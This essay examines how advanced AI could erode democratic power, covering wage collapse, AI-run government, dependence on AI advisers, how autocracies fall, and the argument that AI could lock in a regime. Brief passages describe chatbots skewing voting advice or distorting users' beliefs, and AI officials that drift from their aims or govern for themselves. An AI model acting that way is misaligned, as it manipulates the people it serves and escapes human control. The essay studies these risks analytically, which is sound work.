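Before the first election, AI takes over accounting, customer service and most programming. Many people's wages rise, and the voters, who are doing well, re-elect the government. The rise in wages fits a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, in which wages grow as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. At first, machines take over the tasks around a person's work, which makes the remaining human part more valuable. Later, too many people compete for the few tasks left. Ten years of rising pay would therefore not show that workers were safe.

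By the second election, AI drafts most laws and decides most claims for benefits. Waiting times fall, and ministries stop replacing officials who retire. The public may well approve. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans, 40 percent of Americans and more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The survey is old, and respondents may have been judging politicians more than AI.

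Wages then collapse, and at the third election every party promises a dividend paid from taxes on AI companies. The winner keeps the promise. The government now collects 300 billion dollars, only 30 billion of it from ordinary people, and pays them 200 billion. If they all refused to pay taxes, the government would lose a tenth of its revenue, compared with four-fifths before wages collapsed. It could also stop the dividend of anyone who refused.

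A party that wants to return the important decisions to humans easily wins the fourth election. Its ministers ask how the benefits system decides who qualifies, but only the system can explain it, because no official has done the job for fifteen years. The AI companies, which supply most of the government's revenue, warn that they will invest elsewhere. The ministers' AI advisers predict that the reforms would shrink the dividend, and that prediction may be right. The government gives up most of its programme.

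The voters can still replace their rulers, but doing so no longer changes how they are governed. Nobody has rigged a vote, and a democracy index might hardly change. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, asked how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. These voters are in a similar position to the British monarch, who lives very comfortably and still approves every law, but last refused to approve one in 1708.

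The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. A government with strong public support could hire people, train them and accept a smaller dividend for a few years. The longer it waited, the more this would cost, because fewer people would remember how to do the work. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a democracy would get that far.

### Redistribution and spending power

Some people expect voters to demand redistribution once AI has displaced most workers. The political economist Andrew Hall describes a similar situation, which he calls "jobless prosperity". According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, he warns that large job losses during an economic boom could produce a populist backlash against AI. Such a backlash would be evidence that voters still had political power, but it can also bring to power people who weaken courts and the press.

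Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory to explain why elected leaders would respond. The theory starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has 10 billion dollars to spend on those supporters. A dictator who needs 10,000 people can give each of them a million dollars. An elected leader in our imaginary country needs about 10 million voters and could give each only 1,000 dollars. Hospitals or schools that everyone can use are a cheaper way to win them over. This argument applies whether or not the voters have jobs.

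Goldstein and Salib's other point, that redistribution keeps people powerful as customers, holds only if people keep their share of national income. Suppose people receive 40 percent of national income as dividends, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, and the dividends grow by 2 percent. After twenty years people are almost 50 percent richer, but their share has fallen to about 9 percent. The rest of the economy could consist largely of AI companies building data centres and selling to one another. Voters who judge a government by whether their own lives are improving would have no obvious reason to complain. A law setting the dividend at a fixed share of national income would prevent people's share from falling, unless the law was repealed.

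### When wages survive, and when they don't

Goldstein and Salib argue that people might keep well-paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can either do research worth 1,000 dollars or write ten legal letters, while a person can write one letter. The AI needs only six minutes to write a letter, but in that time it could do research worth 100 dollars, so it makes sense to pay a person up to 100 dollars to write the letter instead. If better AI made the research ten times as valuable, that limit would rise to 1,000 dollars, so improvements in AI could raise human wages.

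The example assumes that computing power is scarce and that there is plenty of valuable research to do. If another copy of the system could run for a dollar an hour, it could write a letter for ten cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that.

People might also keep some jobs, perhaps as nurses, priests or footballers, simply because customers prefer a person. Goldstein and Salib note that this preference may grow as people get richer. Such work would then become a larger part of the economy.

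The wage argument fails, as its proponents acknowledge, if AI competes with people for the scarce resources they need to live. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person housed and fed for a day could instead run AI systems that earn 5,000 dollars. The person would have to pay about that much for them. Someone who worked eight hours at 100 dollars an hour, an excellent wage by today's standards, would earn only 800 dollars and could not afford to stay alive.

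Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but the land that grew its feed had become more valuable for other purposes. People are in a better position because many own land and all can ask a government to reserve some land and energy for human use.

### Votes that still bind

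Taxing AI companies, fixing the dividend as a share of income and reserving land for people all require a government that does what voters want. Goldstein and Salib take that for granted when they assume that an elected leader needs the support of half the voters. Leaders need that support because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would stop cooperating with someone who lost an election and stayed in office. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues more generally that political institutions depend on the underlying distribution of power. If machines did the work of the officials and soldiers, a leader might need only 10,000 supporters, and the cheapest policy would be to pay them well.

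This objection does not defeat Goldstein and Salib's case, because people will probably want redistribution before machines have replaced most officials and soldiers, while their votes still bind the government. The danger is that they will settle for payments and leave the rest for later.

Voters in 2026 were able to impose their will on AI companies in at least one respect. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore pointed out that people across the United States had been removing local officials who approved data centres. She also mentioned a New York proposal for a moratorium on building them. Data centres compete with people for land and electricity, so these fights bear directly on the condition under which the wage argument fails.

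Lepore is otherwise gloomy. Szalai's (2026) review gives her definition of the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". She points out that American officials have used machines to count the census since the late nineteenth century, and she does not object to governments using machines as such. She objects to unelected companies taking over public debate and the work of government, so that people live under what she called, in NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), "government by machine instead of government by consent". She thinks most of this happened by accident. Pollsters, for example, switched from knocking on doors to telephoning, which was harmless and cheaper.

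Her account of how it happened, through many small and sensible steps, supports Kulveit and colleagues. But she also claims abundant evidence that digital tools have undermined democracy around the world, while research on the internet supports the weaker claim that they have contributed, to a degree that varies a lot between countries. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes the present more accurately in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025). He writes that people are already being governed with AI, but that AI will not fully govern them any time soon.

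Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist who worked for years at Google DeepMind, is more worried about leaders who want to rule as autocrats. His book *AI and Political Freedom* came out on 6 October 2026. The publisher's description (Ingram Academic, *AI and Political Freedom*) includes unemployment, emergency powers and politicised surveillance among the dangers. These could easily combine. Mass unemployment might lead to riots, which would give a president an excuse to declare an emergency and watch his opponents. Gradual change could therefore end with a leader suddenly seizing power when few people were still in a position to refuse him.

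### Free to choose, but at an adviser's mercy

People could also lose freedom in their private lives even if the state left them alone. Imagine a woman who asks an AI assistant which job to take, whether to appeal against a tax bill, what her rash means and how to vote. Nobody forbids her anything, so by Berlin's standard of non-interference she is completely free. But if the company that runs the assistant can change its advice whenever it likes, without her noticing and without having to answer for it, she is in the same position as the slave with the kindly master.

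People have always relied on doctors and lawyers, who also know things their clients don't. But the law holds these advisers accountable, and a patient can get a second opinion. A bad doctor misleads hundreds of people, while a company that adjusts a popular AI assistant changes the advice that many millions receive on the same day.

People seem to follow AI advice readily. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute ran a trial with about 2,300 British adults, some of whom spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o. About three-quarters of those who talked to the model later reported following its advice, though it did not make them happier in the long run. In a 2026 study, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to give some wrong answers. Compared with people who had no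 chatbot, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, so many evidently did not check its answers.

Serious cases seem rare but may be increasing. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and reported in January 2026 that fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Such conversations were more common when people asked about relationships, and their share had grown over time. Some users apparently sent Claude's drafts to their partners word for word. Users also rated such conversations more highly than others, so a company that gives customers what they like may make them more dependent. Anthropic was studying its own product, but the findings are unfavourable to it.

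None of these studies measures domination. Following good advice is sensible, and it will be sensible more often as AI improves. A person becomes unfree when she can no longer judge the advice or do without it, and when whoever controls it answers to nobody. There is some evidence that using AI makes people less able to do without it. After doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28 percent before. People who have lost a skill find it harder to stop using the AI, which gives them less leverage over whoever controls it.

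This private dependence becomes political when people ask chatbots how to vote. Lepore calls 2026 the first AI election, partly because voters are doing this (Harvard FAS, *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*). Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots with invented voters whose views matched a range of parties. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first. Probably nobody intended this, but a company or government that controlled the chatbots could skew their advice on purpose.

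### AI that works for citizens

AI can also make citizens harder to fool. In WRVO's *Nathan Sanders on the Campbell Conversations* (2026), Sanders, who wrote *Rewiring Democracy* with Schneier, describes a Brazilian group that has used AI to look for corruption for about ten years. One Brazilian project of this kind, Serenata de Amor, built a program that searched the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious meals and journeys. The program relied on Congress publishing those claims. AI greatly reduces the work of checking officials, but someone still has to force them to release their records.

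Knowledge also gives insiders an advantage in lawmaking. In Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026), Schneier argues that AI can help legislators write bills with less reliance on lobbyists and help local candidates run for office. The California news organization CalMatters uses AI to transcribe the state legislature's public hearings and combines the transcripts with voting and donation records, so reporters and voters can see what legislators said, how they voted and who gave them money. This helps people understand the law as long as they can check the sources. But if AI-written laws became too complicated to follow without an AI to explain them, people would depend on AI in another way.

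Hall hopes for much more. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he sees AI as an opportunity similar to the printing press, which the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet credited with leading to modern democracy. But printing took a long time to have that effect, and absolute monarchs also had printers.

The best experimental evidence concerns deliberation. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published tests of an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on questions such as immigration, and the AI wrote a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it in response to the members' criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided. Taiwan used a similar approach on a real policy question in 2024, when it invited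 several hundred randomly chosen citizens to discuss online fraud in small groups, with AI helping to summarize their views. It later passed a law that made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements.

These results are encouraging but limited. Most of the participants in Tessler's tests were not deciding anything, and people may be less agreeable when their taxes depend on the outcome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that much of the prominent research on AI and democracy is about deliberation and the random selection of citizens, and that AI companies have funded some of it. Tessler and several colleagues worked for Google DeepMind. Helping people agree is useful, but agreement made little difference in the imaginary country, where the voters had reached it by the fourth election.

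Lepore thinks democratic deliberation has to take place among people sitting in a room together. That would exclude many people who work shifts or care for children, and Athens needed to pay its citizens to attend. But people who meet in person learn how many others agree with them without trusting any company's count.

### Ownership and design

Whether AI helps citizens depends on who can change what it does. Schneier wants a public option, an AI system provided by a government or public body as an alternative to companies' products. Swiss universities released an open model of this kind, called Apertus, in September 2025. A public model would protect people from a company that abused its position, but a government that ran the only good assistant would have the same power over its users. Several independent suppliers would be safer if people could switch between them and take their records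 with them. After years of telling one assistant about her health, work and family, a person may now find it hard to start again with another.

The law could also require an assistant to act in its user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client, and forbid its owner from selling influence over its advice. Outside testers would have to check for compliance, because users can't. The Dutch regulator's test shows that such testing is possible without access to a model's internal workings, at least for crude biases. A subtle bias that affected only some users just before an election would be much harder to find.

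Protecting citizens' influence over the government is harder than protecting their choice of AI assistant. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring people to oversee the critical ones, and taxing AI to pay for human participation. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, since every limit makes somebody worse off and gives them a reason to evade it, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Parliaments, courts and ministries could make a modest start by keeping enough people who can do the work themselves, even when AI does it better, just as airlines still make pilots practise landing by hand. A government elected to change direction would then have staff who could explain how, for example, the benefits system works.

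## Whether a freedom once lost could return

Losing freedom, whether in a coup or by small steps, would be less frightening if people could expect to get it back. Until now they have usually had reason to hope. Hitler spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. No dictatorship has yet made itself permanent. Whether advanced AI could help one do so depends on what brought the earlier ones down.

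### How autocracies have ended

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik identified 316 autocrats who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
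| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik argues that insiders are so dangerous to a dictator because no court or other outside authority can make him keep his bargains with them. Their only protection is the threat to replace him. A few rulers, such as Stalin and Fidel Castro, became too powerful for that threat to work. Rulers like these usually leave office in other ways. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi.

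Military coups have become less common. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups accounted for almost half of all autocrats' exits, including peaceful ones, in the 1960s and 1970s, but for less than a tenth in the decade to 2012. The share of autocrats who left amid revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War.

The fall of a dictator often does little for freedom. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed only 20 percent of autocrats' exits from power between 1950 and 2012. It followed 45 percent of the exits caused by revolts but only 10 percent of those caused by coups. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, defining a regime as rule by a particular group rather than by one person. Most regimes survived the loss of a leader.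 When a regime collapsed, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time, as in Iran in 1979, when the clerics replaced the shah.

Coups are the most common way for dictators to fall, and they need insiders with forces of their own. Revolts are the way most likely to lead to democracy, and they usually need enforcers to hold back. AI that took over the work of soldiers and officials would therefore make both harder.

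### The Soviet collapse

Economic failure does not appear in Svolik's table because it works through other causes. By the early 1980s the Soviet economy was barely growing, and a fall in oil prices in 1986 weakened it further. But poverty alone seldom ends a dictatorship. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985. The party leadership then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54 and believed the system needed reform. He relaxed censorship, allowed partly competitive elections in 1989 and declined to rescue the communist governments of eastern Europe. Several Soviet republics demanded independence.

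In August 1991 senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, an elite KGB unit did not storm it, and the coup failed within three days. The Soviet Union ceased to exist that December.

Almost every cause except foreign invasion played some part in the Soviet collapse, so it is hard to say which were necessary. A younger Brezhnev might have kept the system going for decades. Freedom returned unevenly. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became lasting democracies, while Russia had competitive elections in the 1990s and then lost them under Vladimir Putin.

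### The arithmetic of permanence

If a regime has the same chance of falling every year, we can calculate its chance of surviving any number of years. A regime with a 2 percent yearly chance of falling has a 98 percent chance of surviving one year, about a 96 percent chance (0.98 × 0.98) of surviving two, and about a 50 percent chance of surviving 34. In Geddes and colleagues' data, about 2 percent of monarchies and 13 percent of military regimes fell in a typical year. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

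| Yearly chance of falling | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 years | about 1 in a million | practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

A regime as durable as the monarchies would have to cut its yearly risk of collapse by a factor of about 200 to become nearly permanent. Removing one cause of collapse would not be enough. If coups accounted for half of the 2 percent yearly risk and AI ended them, the regime would have even odds of lasting 69 years instead of 34. Only a technology that removed nearly all the causes together would have a much larger effect.

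Autocracy can also outlast any particular regime. Emperors ruled China for more than two thousand years, although many dynasties fell. Each collapse gave new rulers a chance to govern differently, but they needed farmers and soldiers much as the old ones had, and they set up another empire. If AI made ordinary people unnecessary to any ruler, new rulers might likewise replace old ones without freedom returning.

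### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian state, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, could last. In his summary on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less oppressive after Mao died.

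Caplan thinks the main problem for totalitarian states is succession. A founder may be a fanatic, but his successors have to keep believing in a system they did not create. Free neighbours make this harder, because officials can see that people abroad are richer and happier. A world government would remove that comparison, so Caplan regards it as the greatest political danger. According to Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more.

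He admits that this figure is a guess. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, but calls its calculation highly simplified.

Caplan may also put too much weight on succession. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice in North Korea, next door to a much richer democracy. China's Communist Party changed its policies after Mao but stayed in power. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power before they grow old. Immortality would therefore mainly help dictators who had already dealt with the threat from insiders.

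### How AI could fix a political order in place

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case that AI could make a regime nearly permanent. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that lock-in would be feasible with such AI, but do not claim that it is likely.

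One argument that lost freedom might never return starts with how a regime could preserve its goals. A written constitution doesn't record what its authors would have thought about a new problem, so later readers reinterpret it. A regime could instead store a whole AI system that had learned its founders' aims in detail, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard question arose. Keeping several copies would protect the system from damage. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error before the next check and the majority prevails, the chance of a wrong result is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the regime would keep its copies in many places.

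The regime would also need officials who carried out these goals faithfully. Human officials grow old, want things for themselves and sometimes change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues think AI officials could avoid these problems, but are less sure of this part of their argument because an AI system's aims might gradually change as it learns about the world. They suggest often resetting each system to a version that has passed its tests, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. A very cautious regime could forbid philosophical debate or even stop technological progress so that its AI officials never faced an unfamiliar question.

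Finally, the regime would need to have no serious rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then use AI to watch everyone else.

Renting chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost an estimated 10 dollars an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would have cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, around seven times the world's economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost about 7 percent of that output. Much less surveillance might be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

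| Past cause of collapse | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies and a successor changes course | Stored goals and AI systems that do not age |
| Insiders turn on the ruler | Officials and guards with no ambitions of their own |
| The people revolt | AI workers and police, and surveillance of everyone else |
| A foreign army invades, or free neighbours set an example | The absence of any independent state |

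Their list of past causes omits economic failure. A regime run by AI could still become poor, but poverty would threaten it less if its police would work without pay and its officials could not compare their lives with those of people abroad.

### Rivals, mistakes and surprises

Goldstein and Salib object that no institution in history has been dominant in the sense this argument requires. They see lock-in as mainly a question of how such an institution could arise, which better AI alone would not explain. Elections, separated powers and individual rights all make it harder for anyone to become dominant, and they doubt that people living under these protections would agree to give them up. Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this objection, suggesting that groups with different values might want a compromise that AI could enforce forever. Goldstein and Salib see no reason to prefer this to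 ordinary contracts and laws, which people can make as strong or as lasting as they need.

This is a good answer to the idea that free countries would choose lock-in, but it is less reassuring about countries that are already unfree, or about a coup. A government also only has to deter invasion, not dominate the world, to keep its own people unfree for a very long time. States with nuclear weapons can already deter invasion, and foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 rulers in Svolik's data.

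However, rivalry between countries would make some methods of lock-in harder to sustain. A state that stopped research to keep its AI officials from changing would fall behind countries that continued, and might eventually be unable to defend itself. To keep up, it would have to let its AI systems learn, which could change them. Free countries could also take in refugees and broadcast news into the state, although neither has brought down the government of North Korea.

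Errors in the AI itself are another threat to the regime. Extra copies protect against random damage, but not against a flaw that every copy shares. If the designers misunderstood what they wanted, a thousand identical systems would all make the same mistake. Testing might reveal the flaw, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some situations are too long or complicated to simulate. They are also uncertain about hacking, since a single attack might do more damage where control is very centralized.

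Such failures would not necessarily set anyone free. If the AI officials stopped serving the regime, they might govern for themselves. People would regain power only if they survived the breakdown and organized a government before someone else took control.

The future may also bring changes that nobody has thought of. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime must keep its yearly risk of collapse near 0.01 percent, including the risk from unknown causes. Surviving for fifty years would be weak evidence that its risk is that low, because a regime with a 2 percent yearly risk has a 36 percent chance of lasting that long. Holden Karnofsky argues that this century may shape the very long-term future, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in a weak point of his case and his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

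These objections are strongest against claims that a tyranny could last millions of years, but they matter less to people now alive. A tyranny with a 0.1 percent risk of ending each year would still have a 90 percent chance of outliving everyone born on the day it began, even though that risk is ten times too high to make its survival for a millennium nearly certain.

### Accepting surveillance for safety

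Fear of something worse might also lead people to accept the surveillance that lock-in requires. In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been useful or at least survivable, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. As an example, he imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion using glass, metal and an electric current.

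If only one person in 10 million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be 800 such people in a world of 8 billion. Punishment would not deter someone who expected to die, so the police would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand. Bostrom described an extreme solution in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He also thought some dangers would need effective global governance. He did not advise building this system now, and he recognized that it could help a despot.

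Caplan fears that turning to world government for protection against such dangers will bring about a greater one, totalitarianism. An essay from the Cato Institute adds that nobody could escape a bad world government by emigrating. Bostrom's argument still has force, because people killed by a cheap weapon have no freedom either. If the choice really were between extinction and surveillance, most people would probably accept surveillance.

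Governments can usually guard against dangerous technologies without watching everyone. They limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to make. Similar controls on laboratories, together with vaccines and better ventilation, could reduce the danger from engineered diseases. These measures would fail against a weapon that needed only glass and metal, but nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

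Total surveillance would also make lock-in easier. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilization that wants to avoid destruction has to deal with such weapons, so a permanent regime would not be the only kind that had to watch for them. Voters might approve a system to catch mass murderers and later elect someone who used it to find opponents. A law could limit what the system looked for, but the leader's opponents would need some way to enforce that law while he was watching them.

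### Could free institutions last as long?

AI could make tyranny more durable without doing the same for freedom. Suppose a free country has a 0.5 percent chance of losing its freedom each year, and an unfree country has a 2 percent chance of regaining it. In the long run, countries will be free about 80 percent of the time. If the chance of regaining freedom falls to 0.01 percent, they will be free only about 2 percent of the time. To get back to 80 percent, free countries would have to reduce their yearly risk of losing freedom to 0.0025 percent.

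This is a reason to entrench free institutions, which means making them very hard to abolish. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A leader with enough obedient soldiers could ignore a constitution, but he might find it harder to ignore AI systems that refused to help him. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an order that resists all change except the kinds it is meant to allow, such as change through democratic votes and moral reflection.

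Incorruptible AI that enforced a constitution would also preserve its founders' mistakes. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved another amendment, which would have permanently prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. If incorruptible AI had enforced such a rule, no later majority could have repealed it peacefully.

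*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* calls locking in democracy a dilemma, since it would prevent tyranny but also rule out any better system people might discover. Goldstein and Salib's defence of democracy also favours keeping decisions reversible. Losers accept an election because they may win the next one, so every policy is provisional. The two would still put some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the American Bill of Rights does.

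Entrenching the power to change things is easier to justify than entrenching particular policies. A rule that rulers must face fair elections only stops later generations from giving up the power to choose their rulers. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person cannot use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him decide. The argument is stronger for a whole people, since those who voted to end elections would also bind children who had no vote.

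Even this narrow rule needs details that later generations may want to change. It has to specify who can vote, and few people in 1800 would have included women. Future voters may have to decide whether to include AI systems. An AI guardian that enforced the founders' definition of a fair election might block attempts to extend the vote as well as attacks on it.

A slower procedure would allow more time for correction. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament approves the same text twice, with a general election in between. AI could help enforce such a rule without deciding what the constitution should say. A party with lasting support could still vote to end democracy, and no procedure can prevent that while leaving everything open to change.
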